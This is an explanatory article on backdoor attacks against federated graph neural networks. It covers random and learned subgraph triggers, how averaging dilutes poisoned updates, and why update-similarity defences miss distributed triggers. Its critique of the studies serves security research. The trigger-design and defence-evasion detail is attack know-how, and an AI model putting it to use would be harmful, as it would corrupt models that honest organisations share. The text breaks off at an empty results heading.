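# Backdoor attacks in federated graph learning

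## How graph models are trained across clients, and how a backdoor enters

Federated graph learning lets several organisations train one model on graph data without showing each other that data. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, or the accounts of a social network and the links between them. Each organisation, or client, trains a model on its own graphs and sends the model to a central server, which merges the clients' models into one. *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pharmaceutical institutions, which would benefit greatly from each other's data but cannot disclose it for commercial reasons.

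Federated training keeps each client's graphs private, so nobody else can check them, and a malicious client can alter its own training graphs unseen to corrupt the shared model. In a backdoor attack, the client plants a small pattern of edges (the trigger) in some of its graphs and gives those graphs a label it chooses (the target label). The finished model then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but outputs the target label whenever the trigger is present. Researchers first developed this kind of attack on images, and most of the defences were also developed for images. Whether those defences protect graph models is much less clear, partly because of how graph models compute.

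### Message passing and readout

Write a graph as $G=(V,E)$, with nodes $V$ and edges $E$. A computer usually stores the edges as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 wherever an edge joins the node of that row to the node of that column. Nodes mostly carry features as well: the element of an atom, say, or the age of an account. A graph neural network turns all this into a prediction by message passing, a scheme to which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave a general form that covers at least eight earlier models. Every node $v$ starts with its features as its state, $h_v^0$, and each layer of the network then updates that state from the node's neighbours $N(v)$:

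$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{w\in N(v)} M_t(h_v^t, h_w^t, e_{vw})\Big)$$

Here $M_t$ computes a message from each neighbour, $e_{vw}$ stands for any features of the edge, and $U_t$ combines the messages with the node's old state. Training fits both functions. After $T$ layers, a node's state depends on everything within $T$ steps of it. To label a whole graph, the network pools the final states with a readout function $R$:

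$$\hat{y} = R\big(\{h_v^T : v \in V\}\big)$$

$R$ is often just a sum or a mean. To label a single node, the network classifies that node's own final state instead.

A toy case shows how much the edges matter. Take three nodes in a row, a–b–c, with states 1, 0 and 2, and let every layer simply add the neighbours' states to a node's own. After one layer the states are 1, 3 and 2, after two they are 4, 6 and 5, and a sum readout gives 15. Now join a to c. No feature has changed, yet two layers give 9, 9 and 9, and the readout gives 27. An attacker who can only redraw a few edges has plenty to work with. (Real networks add learned weights. GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN, the architectures that recur in the attack studies, differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours.)

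### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to train across clients comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had mobile phones in mind. A round has three steps. The server picks a random share of the clients and sends them the current global model $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model for a few passes over its own data and returns the result, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages what comes back, with weights in proportion to the clients' data:

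$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k\in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $S_t$ is the set of chosen clients, $n_k$ the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ their total. Then the next round begins, typically for some hundreds of rounds.

McMahan and colleagues tested parameter averaging on digit recognition. Averaging two neural networks that started from different random parameters produced a bad model, but averaging two that started from the same parameters and trained on different data produced a model with a lower loss than either. The download step gives clients the same starting parameters in every round. This presumably helps the attacker too, since a malicious client's model also starts from those parameters and its changes are averaged in like any other client's.

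Graph studies differ in how much weight they give each client. Xu and colleagues weight all clients equally, while the node-classification version in *A Comprehensive Data-centric Overview of Federated Graph Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) weights each client by the number of nodes it holds. When weight depends on data size and the server relies on each client to report its own, a malicious client can gain influence by exaggerating that size.

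### Three ways to divide graph data

In the graph-level setting, each client holds many whole graphs. For example, several laboratories might each have a collection of molecules and together train a model that predicts some property of a molecule. In the node-level setting, each client holds one piece of a larger graph, as when regional operators of a social network each know their own users and want to classify individual accounts. In the vertical setting, clients hold different information about the same nodes, as when a bank has its customers' loan histories and a shop has the same people's purchases. Federated averaging cannot be used unchanged in the vertical setting because the two parties' models take different inputs. The parties instead combine intermediate results for each customer, and attacks take a different form.

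Clients' data are rarely alike, and graphs can differ in more ways than images can. As with images, clients can differ in their labels, features and amount of data. Labels differ, for example, when one laboratory has mostly active compounds and another mostly inactive ones. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of these attacks, simulates uneven labels by sending graphs with a given label to a given client with a set probability, and uneven quantity by giving clients very different numbers of graphs.

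Clients' data can also differ in structure, a difference peculiar to graphs. One client's piece may be dense and another's sparse, or edges may mostly join similar nodes in one piece and dissimilar nodes in another. Wu and colleagues count this among the things that degrade the shared model. In the node-level setting, edges can also run between clients. If a user's friend belongs to another operator, the edge between them may be missing from both clients' data, and then no message passes along it. In the toy graph above, if c sits with another client, node a ends with state 2 instead of 4, though nothing about a has changed. Researchers mostly produce such pieces artificially, by cutting one public graph with a partitioning algorithm such as Louvain or Metis, and the cut itself creates part of the unevenness they then study. Liu and colleagues also let pieces overlap, so that several clients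 hold some of the same nodes.

### The trigger as a subgraph

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, proposed the attack that most later ones build on, for ordinary training with all the data in one place. Their trigger is a small random subgraph of $t$ nodes. The attacker picks $t$ nodes of a training graph at random, replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges, and changes the graph's label to the target label. After training on a mixture of clean and altered graphs, the model associates the trigger with the target label, and the attacker can plant the trigger in a test graph to get that label.

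The attacker wants the model to assign the target label to any input containing the trigger while keeping its accuracy on other inputs unchanged, because a visible drop would reveal the attack before anyone used the model. These aims conflict, and four settings control the balance between them: the number of trigger nodes, the trigger's density (the share of its possible edges that are present), the method used to generate it, and the poisoning rate (the share of training graphs that contain it). By default, Zhang and colleagues used a trigger with 20% as many nodes as the average graph, a density of 0.8 and a poisoning rate of 5%. In their Twitter data, each graph shows a user and that user's contacts, and the task is to detect fake accounts. The default trigger for this data has 13 nodes and about 62 edges. The target label is "genuine", so a successful attack makes the model classify a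 fake account as genuine.

They also measured what happens when the trigger is missing from one stage or both. The table gives the share of test graphs from other classes that received the target label.

| Trigger planted in | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| both | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

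The bottom row gives the attack's success rate, which is similar on all three datasets. The row above it shows that, on Bitcoin and COLLAB, a clean model already gives the target label to about half the graphs that carry the trigger, because the rewiring disrupts its predictions. The backdoor itself adds 27 points on Bitcoin and 23 on COLLAB, compared with 58 on Twitter. Accuracy on clean graphs fell by two or three points in each case. Few later papers report the clean-model baseline, and without it a success rate of 75% is hard to interpret.

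In federated learning, this method is a form of data poisoning, in which the malicious client alters its training graphs and then follows the training protocol exactly. In model poisoning, the client tampers with the training procedure or the trained parameters, for instance by multiplying its update by a large factor before sending it. Xu and colleagues chose data poisoning because oversized updates are easy for a server to detect.

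### What the attacker knows and can do

Most studies give a malicious client the same modest powers. It knows its own training graphs and the global model. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes no further knowledge. Xu and colleagues assume the client also knows the number of clients, the model's architecture and the aggregation rule, because federated learning reveals these to all participants. A malicious client can plant triggers in its own graphs, within limits on trigger size and on the share of graphs it poisons, and it usually does so in every round. It cannot interfere with other clients' data or training, or with the averaging.

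This threat model assumes an honest server that averages correctly. However, the server never receives a training graph, and Xu and colleagues note that existing frameworks give it no way to verify that a client trained properly. *FedLSG* (2026), a defence paper, allows for an attacker who changes which clients it controls from one round to the next.

Two of the usual assumptions are open to question. The first is that a large share of clients can be malicious. Xu and colleagues put two or three malicious clients among five, which is a high proportion for a consortium of laboratories. They kept to five because the molecule datasets are so small that more clients would each have too little to train on. The second is that an attacker can get the trigger into the input when the model is used. A fraudster who runs a dozen accounts can make them follow each other in any pattern, but rewiring a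 molecule's bonds at random may produce a compound that could not exist.

### How studies score an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that receive the target label. The term "backdoor accuracy" is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues use it for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean graphs, whereas Yang and colleagues use it for attack success rate.

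When comparing attack success rates, the choice of test graphs matters more than the metric's name. Xu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, plant the trigger only in test graphs whose true label is not the target. Yang and colleagues plant it in all test graphs, including those already in the target class. If half of a test set has the target label and the model classifies all of that half correctly, an attack that flips 60% of the other half to the target label scores 60% by the first measure and 80% by the second. Results from the two kinds of study therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

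In federated learning there is the further question of whose inputs to test. Liu and colleagues report success on the malicious clients' data and, separately, a transferred attack success rate on the honest ones:

$$\text{TASR} = \frac{1}{K-M}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \text{ASR}_i$$

with $K$ clients in all, $M$ of them malicious, and $\text{ASR}_i$ the success rate on client $i$'s own data with the trigger added. In their main results for the GCN architecture, with five clients, most node-level attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the malicious side, but the transferred rate they report is 24.52%. At graph level the best attack reached 82.24%, and the transferred rate was 61.86%. Part of the gap may come from their scoring each client with that client's own parameters, so that a malicious client's score can reflect its local model more than the shared one. For an honest participant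 who wants to know how much danger it is in, the transferred rate is the figure to look at.

In *SoK*, a review of distributed backdoor attacks that centres on images, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) insist that durability means the attack's success measured after malicious updates have stopped and only honest training has followed. A high success rate while poisoning continues does not show that the backdoor will last.

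### Why image triggers do not carry over

An image trigger can be a coloured patch in the same corner of every picture. In the best-known distributed attack on images, four malicious clients each train on a quarter of a square, and the complete square in the top-left corner sets off the backdoor at test time. Graph nodes have no such fixed positions. Their numbering is arbitrary, and a sum readout gives the same answer whatever their order, so the network has to recognise the trigger by its shape. The shape does not have to be exact. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger of the same size and density for every Twitter graph, the attack worked 81% of the time, against 82% with one fixed trigger.

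Variation in graph size is a second obstacle. Image models generally take inputs of one size, so a patch covers the same fraction of every picture. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, AIDS molecules average about 16 nodes and graphs in the DD dataset about 284, so a four-node trigger would cover a quarter of an average AIDS molecule but about 1.4% of an average DD graph. Scaling the trigger to the dataset's average size only partly solves this, because graphs within a dataset also vary. When a graph had fewer nodes than the trigger, Zhang and colleagues replaced the whole graph with the trigger.

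The attacker must also choose where in a graph to put the trigger. Yang and colleagues observe that images with the same label tend to have their important pixels close together, but the nodes that decide a graph's label can be anywhere, even among graphs of one class. Placement can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. On the Twitter dataset, Zhang and colleagues got 82% success by choosing the trigger's nodes at random, 68% by choosing the best-connected nodes, and only 28% by choosing the most densely linked group, perhaps because a dense trigger changes little in an already dense part of the graph. On COLLAB, these three strategies and a fourth, choosing the least connected nodes, had success rates within two points of each other. Attackers therefore have no fixed position to use, like the bottom-right corner of an image, and either place the trigger at random or learn where to put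 it for each graph.

This difference also affects defences. Some look for clients whose updates resemble each other, which makes sense when several attackers all put their trigger in the same corner of an image. Xu and colleagues point out that different subgraphs planted in different places need not produce similar updates.

### How averaging dilutes a poisoned update

Averaging is the attacker's first problem, before any defence comes into play. The main experiment of Yang and colleagues gives convenient numbers. There are 40 clients, of which 20%, or 8, are malicious, and the server samples 20 clients in each round. On average, then, 4 of the 20 updates come from malicious clients. With equal weights, the new global model is

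$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.2\,\bar{u}_{\text{mal}} + 0.8\,\bar{u}_{\text{hon}}$$

where $\bar{u}_{\text{mal}}$ is the average change that the malicious clients made to the model and $\bar{u}_{\text{hon}}$ the average change made by the honest ones. Whatever the malicious clients did to the model arrives at a fifth of its strength. Half of a malicious client's graphs carry the trigger in this set-up, so in a typical round about 10% of all the graphs in use are poisoned.

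Random sampling selects between 3 and 5 malicious clients in roughly three rounds out of four, and none in about one round in 600. Their influence is therefore weak in each round but almost always present, and it accumulates. As a crude model, suppose the backdoor has a strength between 0 and 1, which a malicious client's training always raises to 1 and honest training leaves unchanged. If malicious clients contribute a fifth of the average in each round, the backdoor's strength in the global model rises from 0 to $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89, after ten rounds. If honest training instead removes a tenth of the backdoor in each round, the strength levels off near 0.71. Neural networks are not this linear, but the calculation shows why a fifth of the average can be enough, and why so much depends on how honest training affects the backdoor.

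The malicious clients could cancel the dilution by scaling up their updates. If all four multiplied theirs by five, the average would contain their change at full strength. But robust aggregation rules, which filter or clip suspicious updates, are designed to catch updates that large, so most attacks on graphs leave the updates unscaled and rely on repetition.

Repeating the attack fails when there are too few attackers. Xu and colleagues, who average over all clients in every round, tested a single malicious client on TRIANGLES, a synthetic dataset. As the number of clients rose from five to twenty, the malicious client's share of the average fell from 20% to 5%, and its success rate dropped sharply. With a hundred clients, the success rate stayed below 8% on all three architectures they tried.

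For this reason, the fraction of clients that are malicious is a poor measure of an attack. Lian and colleagues argue that what counts is the sequence of malicious updates that reach the average, and they find that most studies report only this fraction. When the original distributed attack on images spread its poisoning over many rounds, it forced every attacker into every round. If the example above did the same, all 8 malicious clients would be among the 20 in each round and would make up 40% of the average instead of 20%. A paper could truthfully describe either attack as having 20% malicious clients.

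## One shared trigger or several local ones: the first experiments

The idea of splitting a trigger among several attackers comes from work on images. In earlier attacks on federated learning, every malicious party trained on the same complete trigger. *DBA* (short for "distributed backdoor attack"; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving each party only a part of it. This is the attack with the square in the top-left corner, split into four. The released code covers three image datasets and one of loan records.

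Two of their findings on images became the benchmark for graphs. In the distributed attack, the complete square fooled the model more often than any single quarter did, although no client had trained on the complete square. In the shared-trigger attack, a single quarter worked much less well than the complete square, so the model had evidently learned the square as a unit. In 2022, Xu and colleagues tested how both attacks behave on graphs, which have no equivalent of an image's top-left corner. To their knowledge, nobody had studied backdoors in federated graph learning before. Xu, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat*, extended the study to two social-network datasets and reported somewhat different figures for the original datasets.

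### How a malicious client plants its trigger

Xu and colleagues took the method that Zhang and colleagues had used for ordinary training and ran it separately at each malicious client. The client first generates a random graph as its trigger using the Erdős–Rényi method, which takes $s$ nodes and joins each pair with probability $\rho$. As in Zhang and colleagues' defaults, $s$ is 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, which the client can estimate from its own graphs, and $\rho$ is 0.8.

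The client then takes a fifth of its training graphs, all from classes other than the target, plants the trigger on randomly chosen nodes of each and relabels them. Edges between the chosen nodes and the rest of the graph stay as they were. Malicious client $i$ trains on these graphs and its clean ones together, looking for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j\in D^i_{\text{trigger}}} \ell\big(w(\Phi(x_j,\kappa^i)),\,y_t\big)\;+\sum_{j\in D^i_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(w(x_j),\,y_j\big)$$

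The function $\Phi$ plants the trigger in graph $x_j$, $\kappa^i$ holds the client's settings (trigger size, density and poisoning rate), $y_t$ is the target label and $\ell$ is the training loss. The first sum falls as the model gives the target label to more poisoned graphs, and the second falls as it labels more clean graphs correctly.

Planting the trigger also changes node features, because each node's feature is its number of neighbours, encoded as a one-hot vector (Xu et al., 2024). In NCI1, a dataset of molecules, an atom has about 2.2 neighbours on average. An atom in the trigger has about four within the trigger alone, so the model can detect these unusual atoms from their features before any message passing.

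At test time the attacker puts all the local triggers into the same graph. The shared-trigger attack uses this combined trigger too, but a single malicious client trains on all of it from the start. Xu and colleagues generate the local triggers first and join them afterwards because, they argue, dividing a graph into subgraphs is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. That is true of some kinds of division, but an attacker can simply sort a trigger's edges into groups, and so could also have started from the whole trigger. With Xu and colleagues' method, each client that joins the distributed attack makes the combined trigger bigger, and the lone client in the shared-trigger attack has to learn that bigger trigger.

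### Datasets and client numbers

The main experiments use two sets of molecular structures, NCI1 (4,110 graphs) and PROTEINS_full (1,113), and a synthetic set called TRIANGLES (45,000). The molecular sets have two classes each, while TRIANGLES has ten, with each graph labeled by the number of triangles in it. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for training, divided unevenly by label among the clients, and the rest for testing. They trained GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models and averaged each result over ten runs.

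In the five-client experiments, two or three clients are malicious. Each client holds about 660 NCI1 training graphs, and each malicious client poisons about 130 of its own. For PROTEINS_full, the numbers are about 180 and 36. TRIANGLES is large enough to divide further, so the experiments on it also use 10 and 20 clients, with 40% or 60% of them malicious, and 100 clients, with 5 to 20 malicious.

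The first experiments use trigger settings chosen to represent a strong attacker. Malicious clients also poison their data in every round until training stops, so the experiments don't measure how long the backdoor would last after poisoning ended.

### Success rates with five clients and with a hundred

With five clients, the distributed attack usually beat or roughly matched the shared-trigger attack. With two malicious clients, the only exception was GCN on TRIANGLES. On NCI1 with GraphSAGE, Xu and colleagues found that the distributed attack led by 3.85 points with two malicious clients and 10.33 with three. In their 2024 article, they instead quote GAT on NCI1, where it led by 17.54 points with two and 20.65 with three.

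Both attacks had much lower success rates on TRIANGLES than on the molecules. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that must distinguish ten classes has less capacity left for learning a trigger. The task itself may be another reason. A four-node trigger with five of its six possible edges contains two triangles, so inserting it changes the triangle count that the model is trained to predict. The backdoor therefore competes with the feature that the model learns to use in clean training.

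The distributed attack's success rate, unlike that of a lone malicious client, held steady as the number of clients rose to 20 with the malicious share fixed. With 100 clients, success depended heavily on the architecture. The table gives success rates in per cent on TRIANGLES, first for the shared-trigger attack and then for the distributed attack. The shared-trigger attack uses one malicious client in every row.

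| Malicious clients in the distributed attack | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 2.76 / 1.07 | 0.29 / 2.51 | 1.96 / 9.30 |
| 10 of 100 | 2.48 / 1.45 | 0.33 / 4.75 | 2.01 / 15.16 |
| 15 of 100 | 2.70 / 2.25 | 0.12 / 8.16 | 2.50 / 17.63 |
| 20 of 100 | 2.67 / 6.84 | 0.12 / 15.24 | 2.40 / 19.99 |

With GraphSAGE, the distributed attack succeeded 20% of the time when 20% of clients were malicious, and 21% of the time when 40% were. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the attack is still effective with 20% malicious clients, but a 20% success rate is weak, since random guessing among ten labels would give the target label 10% of the time. On GCN, the distributed attack stayed below 10% even with 20 malicious clients, and with 15 or fewer it did slightly worse than the shared-trigger attack.

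### Trigger size, density and poisoning rate

Trigger size had the largest effect on attack success. On TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE and two malicious clients out of five, the distributed attack's success rate rose from 0.09 to 0.80 as each local trigger grew from 15% to 30% of the average graph size. Xu and colleagues found no significant effect on clean accuracy, so a larger trigger seemed to help the attacker without a drawback.

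The trigger grew more than the percentages suggest. An average TRIANGLES graph has 21 nodes, so the local trigger went from three nodes to six. Because the number of possible edges grows much faster than the number of nodes, the expected number of trigger edges rose from about 2.4 to 12. The test combined two of these local triggers, which together cover 12 of the 21 nodes and contain about 20 triangles, whereas no graph in the dataset has more than ten. Without a clean-model baseline, the 0.80 can't be attributed entirely to the backdoor.

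The distributed attack also worked better with a denser trigger. With three malicious clients, its success rate rose from 30.10% to 47.96% when the trigger's density increased from 0.5 to 0.8. The average TRIANGLES graph has a density of about 0.16, and Xu and colleagues reason that a trigger is harder for the model to distinguish when its density is close to that of its surroundings. Density made no clear difference to the shared-trigger attack.

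A higher poisoning rate also helped the attacks, though less than a larger trigger did. It lowered clean accuracy in the distributed attack, more so with three malicious clients than with two. It did not lower clean accuracy in the shared-trigger attack, presumably because four honest clients out of five were enough to protect the main task.

### What the attacks cost in clean accuracy

Xu and colleagues measured damage to the main task as the difference in clean-graph accuracy between models trained with and without malicious clients. In most cases, both attacks reduced accuracy by around two points. The large exceptions came from the distributed attack on TRIANGLES. With three malicious clients, it reduced accuracy by 11.11 points on GAT and 9.72 on GraphSAGE, compared with 1.58 and 1.62 for the shared-trigger attack.

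The exceptions were smaller in the later article. For the same dataset, architectures and numbers of clients, Xu and colleagues reported losses of 5.84 and 5.74 points for the distributed attack, and 5.10 and 3.24 for the shared-trigger attack. On GAT, the gap between the two attacks fell from 9.5 points to 0.7. Both sets of figures are averages over ten runs, so differences of a few points in either should not carry much weight.

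In Xu and colleagues' tables for the social-network datasets, the distributed attack reduced accuracy by over three points more than the shared-trigger attack in four of the twelve combinations of dataset, architecture and number of malicious clients. In another four, it reduced accuracy less than the shared-trigger attack. These results do not support their statement that the distributed attack generally reduces accuracy more, by over three points in most cases.

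### Why one piece often works as well as the whole

Xu and colleagues' most surprising result was that, after a shared-trigger attack on graphs, each local trigger alone could work about as well as the whole, even though the malicious client had trained only on the combined trigger. On images, by contrast, a model that had learned the complete square mostly did not respond to a quarter of it.

To find out why the local triggers succeeded nearly as often as the combined one, the researchers tested the malicious client's own model, using GraphSAGE on NCI1, before the server averaged it with the others. The success rates were already close at that point. The malicious client's model had learned the pieces of the trigger separately, so averaging had not broken the trigger up.

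They attribute this to distance. The four parts of the image trigger lie less than three pixels from each other, so a model can easily learn them as one shape. In a graph, each piece lands on randomly chosen nodes, and the pieces may end up far apart. Message passing supports this explanation, because in a network of $T$ layers no single node's state can reflect two pieces more than $2T$ steps apart, so such pieces come together only in the readout. The training data also does not teach the model to require all the pieces at once, because it contains no graph that carries one piece and keeps its true label.

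The local triggers also resemble each other, because every client generates its trigger by the same method, with the same size and density. Each is a small, unusually dense cluster. In ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues had found that a fresh random trigger in every graph worked almost as well as a fixed one. The federated model may likewise have learned to react to dense clusters in general. If so, it would respond to the local triggers in much the same way, despite their differences in detail. Planting a new random graph that no malicious client had used would help to decide between this explanation and the one based on distance.

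In the distributed attack, too, one local trigger worked about as well as the combined one on NCI1 and, except with GraphSAGE, on TRIANGLES. The combined trigger succeeded at least as often as the local ones only on PROTEINS_full, as it had on images. Xu and colleagues think graphs differ from images here because even a slight rewiring can make a graph very different, while a picture with a quarter of the square in it looks nearly the same as the clean picture.

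With three malicious clients, the shared-trigger attack behaved more like its counterpart on images. The combined trigger succeeded more often than before, while the local triggers' success stayed level or fell. Xu and colleagues think this is probably because the model lacks the capacity to learn every piece of a larger trigger well, so it responds only to several pieces together.

### How large the combined trigger is

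The next table lists the trigger sizes that follow from their settings, with $s$ rounded to the nearest whole number. COLLAB and IMDB-BINARY are the two social-network datasets from the 2024 article. In these datasets, each graph shows one person's collaborators and the links between them.

| Dataset | Average graph (nodes, edges) | One local trigger (nodes, edges) | Three joined (nodes, edges) |
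|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 30, 32 | 6, 12 | 18, 36 |
| PROTEINS_full | 39, 73 | 8, 22 | 24, 67 |
| TRIANGLES | 21, 33 | 4, 5 | 12, 14 |
| COLLAB | 74, 2,458 | 15, 84 | 45, 252 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 20, 97 | 4, 5 | 12, 14 |

On NCI1, three joined pieces occupy 60% of the average molecule's atoms and have more edges than the original molecule. A single piece adds 12 edges and overwrites about one, raising the total from 32 to about 43. Three pieces raise it to between 57 and 65, depending on whether edges running from one piece to another survive. Even a single piece makes no chemical sense, because a carbon atom forms at most four bonds, while an atom inside the trigger would have about four to other trigger atoms and, on average, nearly two more to the rest of the molecule.

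No one inspects the molecules used in training, so an implausible one goes unnoticed, but whoever runs the finished model can inspect its inputs at test time. A simple check on the number of bonds per atom would catch either trigger. The distributed attack uses small pieces of the trigger during training and, in its full form, the large combined trigger at test time, when someone might notice it. Since one piece often works as well as all three, an attacker would do better to use only one.

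A trigger of this kind is much easier to hide in a dense social network. On COLLAB, one local trigger has 84 edges, about 3% as many as an average graph, compared with 37% on NCI1. For GCN and GAT, Xu and colleagues still found that the distributed attack had the higher success rate on both social-network datasets. With GAT on IMDB-BINARY, its success rate was higher by about ten percentage points.

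In the larger experiments on TRIANGLES, the combined trigger has more nodes than the average graph, which has 21. Its pieces total 32 nodes with 8 malicious clients and 80 nodes with 20 clients. Either the pieces overlapped heavily or they replaced the graph altogether, but Xu and colleagues do not explain how they fitted the pieces in.

### The distributed attack has more clients

Xu and colleagues present the distributed attack as generally stronger than the shared-trigger attack. However, their shared-trigger attack always has one malicious client, while the distributed attack can have several. Each malicious client poisons the same share of its own data, so if all clients hold equally many graphs, a distributed attack with four malicious clients poisons four times as many graphs as the shared-trigger attack.

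| Clients in total | Malicious clients (shared, distributed) | Malicious share of the average | Share of all training graphs poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2 | 20%, 40% | 4%, 8% |
| 5 | 1, 3 | 20%, 60% | 4%, 12% |
| 20 | 1, 8 | 5%, 40% | 1%, 8% |
| 100 | 1, 20 | 1%, 20% | 0.2%, 4% |

In the last row, the distributed attacker has twenty times the weight in the average and twenty times as many poisoned graphs, so its win is hardly surprising and is weak evidence on whether splitting the trigger helps. The distributed attack's lead also grows from two malicious clients to three, but that comparison has the same problem, because the distributed attack gains a client while the shared-trigger attack only gets a bigger trigger to learn. The bigger trigger seems to have hurt the shared-trigger attack on the social-network datasets. Xu and colleagues report that it became notably less successful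 there, especially with GCN and GraphSAGE, and they again suspect that one local model could not learn all the pieces.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that the distributed attack poisons more data in total and that a shared-trigger attacker could also control several clients in practice. *DBA* describes the shared-trigger attack as one in which several parties each embed the same whole trigger.

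They also correlate attack success with the number of malicious clients, and get coefficients of 0.97 or more for the distributed attack and 0.78 to 0.84 for the shared-trigger attack. They read this as evidence that extra clients benefit the distributed attack more. But a correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is, so it can be 0.97 even when success barely rises as clients are added. The number of malicious clients also never changes in the shared-trigger attack, so its coefficients are for the correlation between success and the number of pieces in the trigger.

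A fair test would give both attacks the same number of malicious clients and the same poisoning rate, and vary only whether each client trains on the whole trigger or a piece. Xu and colleagues come closest in a side experiment where every malicious client used the same local trigger. They say this was no stronger than giving each client a different one, but they give no figures. If the two were about equal, the advantage comes from having several malicious clients, and whether their triggers match matters little. Yang and colleagues later reran the comparison with equal numbers of trigger edges.

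The comparison does show what an attacker gains by controlling more clients. On TRIANGLES, twenty malicious clients among a hundred can implant a modestly effective backdoor in a GraphSAGE model, while a single one achieves almost nothing. Splitting the trigger may also help the attack evade defences, which success rates measured without a defence don't reflect. Xu and colleagues suggest that FoolsGold and FLAME, two defences that compare clients' updates with each other, failed because the malicious updates were too dissimilar.

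## Learning where to place the trigger and what shape to give it: Opt-GDBA

In Xu and colleagues' attack, malicious clients generate triggers at random and place them on randomly chosen nodes, regardless of the graph. Yang and colleagues replaced both random choices with learned ones. In their attack, Opt-GDBA, each malicious client trains a small extra network, called the trigger generator, alongside its copy of the shared model. The generator takes a graph as input and chooses which nodes form the trigger and which of them to connect. Two graphs in the same client's data can therefore carry different triggers in different places, and the shared model has to learn to assign the target label to graphs with any trigger the generators produce.

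There was already some reason to expect a gain from learning the trigger's location and shape, since placement alone had greatly changed how well Zhang and colleagues' triggers worked on Twitter. The attacker can also fit a learned rule to the specific model under attack.

### Scoring the nodes

The generator first gives every node $v$ an importance score, which is the product of two others:

$$s_v = s_v^{\text{edge}} \cdot s_v^{\text{feat}}$$

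The edge score comes from the adjacency matrix and reflects how the node is connected, while the feature score comes from the node's features. Because the generator multiplies the two, a node needs a reasonable score on both. For example, if one node has an edge score of 0.9 and a feature score of 0.1, and another has 0.5 for each, adding the scores would give both nodes 1.0. Multiplying them gives 0.09 and 0.25, so the second node ranks higher.

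### Choosing the location

The generator can turn these scores into a location in two ways. The simpler one selects a fixed number of the highest-scoring nodes, four by default, regardless of the graph's size.

The other way lets the scores decide how many nodes to use. The generator sorts the nodes into clusters with similar scores and plants the trigger on the highest-scoring cluster. For this it has to know how many clusters there are, and it uses the gap statistic to find out. Let $W_k$ measure how much the scores vary within clusters when there are $k$ of them. $W_k$ shrinks as $k$ grows even if the scores have no real clusters, so its size alone settles nothing. The gap statistic compares it with the value to be expected from scores scattered evenly over the same range:

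$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log W_k^{\text{even}}\big] - \log W_k$$

A large gap means that $k$ clusters fit the scores much better than they would fit scores with no cluster structure. If seven nodes score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, the scores form two clusters, and the trigger goes on the first three nodes. Another graph might have one high-scoring node or a dozen, so the learned trigger size adapts to the graph. It can also make an attack stronger simply because the trigger uses more nodes.

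### Drawing the edges

The generator then connects the chosen nodes using attention, a learned weighting that emphasizes some parts of the input. One attention module processes the chosen nodes' edges and another processes their features, and the combined output determines the trigger's shape. The generator also receives the index of the malicious client it belongs to. This lets different clients produce differently shaped triggers for the same graph, which keeps the attack distributed.

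The number of possible trigger shapes depends on the trigger's size. Four nodes have six possible edges, which gives 64 patterns. Since a graph neural network's output doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, only eleven of these are distinct, including the one with no edges. Eight malicious clients with four-node triggers could easily end up with some of the same shapes, though their triggers could still differ in where they are placed and what they are attached to.

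An edge is either present or absent, so gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. Generators of this kind usually give each possible edge a score between 0 and 1 and keep the edges that score above a threshold. During training, they backpropagate the gradient as if the threshold weren't there.

### Training the generator and the model in turn

The generator needs a model to practise on, and the model needs triggers to learn from. A malicious client handles this by alternating between them. In one step it holds the generator fixed, plants the generator's triggers in its poisoned graphs and trains its local model on the poisoned and clean graphs together. The objective is the one from the random attack, except that the trigger now depends on the graph. In the other step the client holds the model fixed and adjusts the generator so that its triggers push graphs towards the target label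 $y_t$ more strongly. In simplified form, with $f_\theta$ for the local model and $G\oplus g_\omega(G,i)$ for graph $G$ carrying the trigger that client $i$ generates for it, the client solves

$$\min_\omega \sum_{G} \ell\big(f_\theta(G\oplus g_\omega(G,i)),y_t\big)$$

The client sends only its model to the server and keeps the generator. In the next round it starts from a new global model, in which honest clients' updates have weakened the backdoor, and tunes the generator again. A random trigger stays the same even if it works poorly on the global model, but a generator can be tuned towards patterns that the global model already tends to associate with the target label. The local model then needs to change less to learn the backdoor, so averaging presumably weakens the backdoor less.

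### Success rates on six datasets

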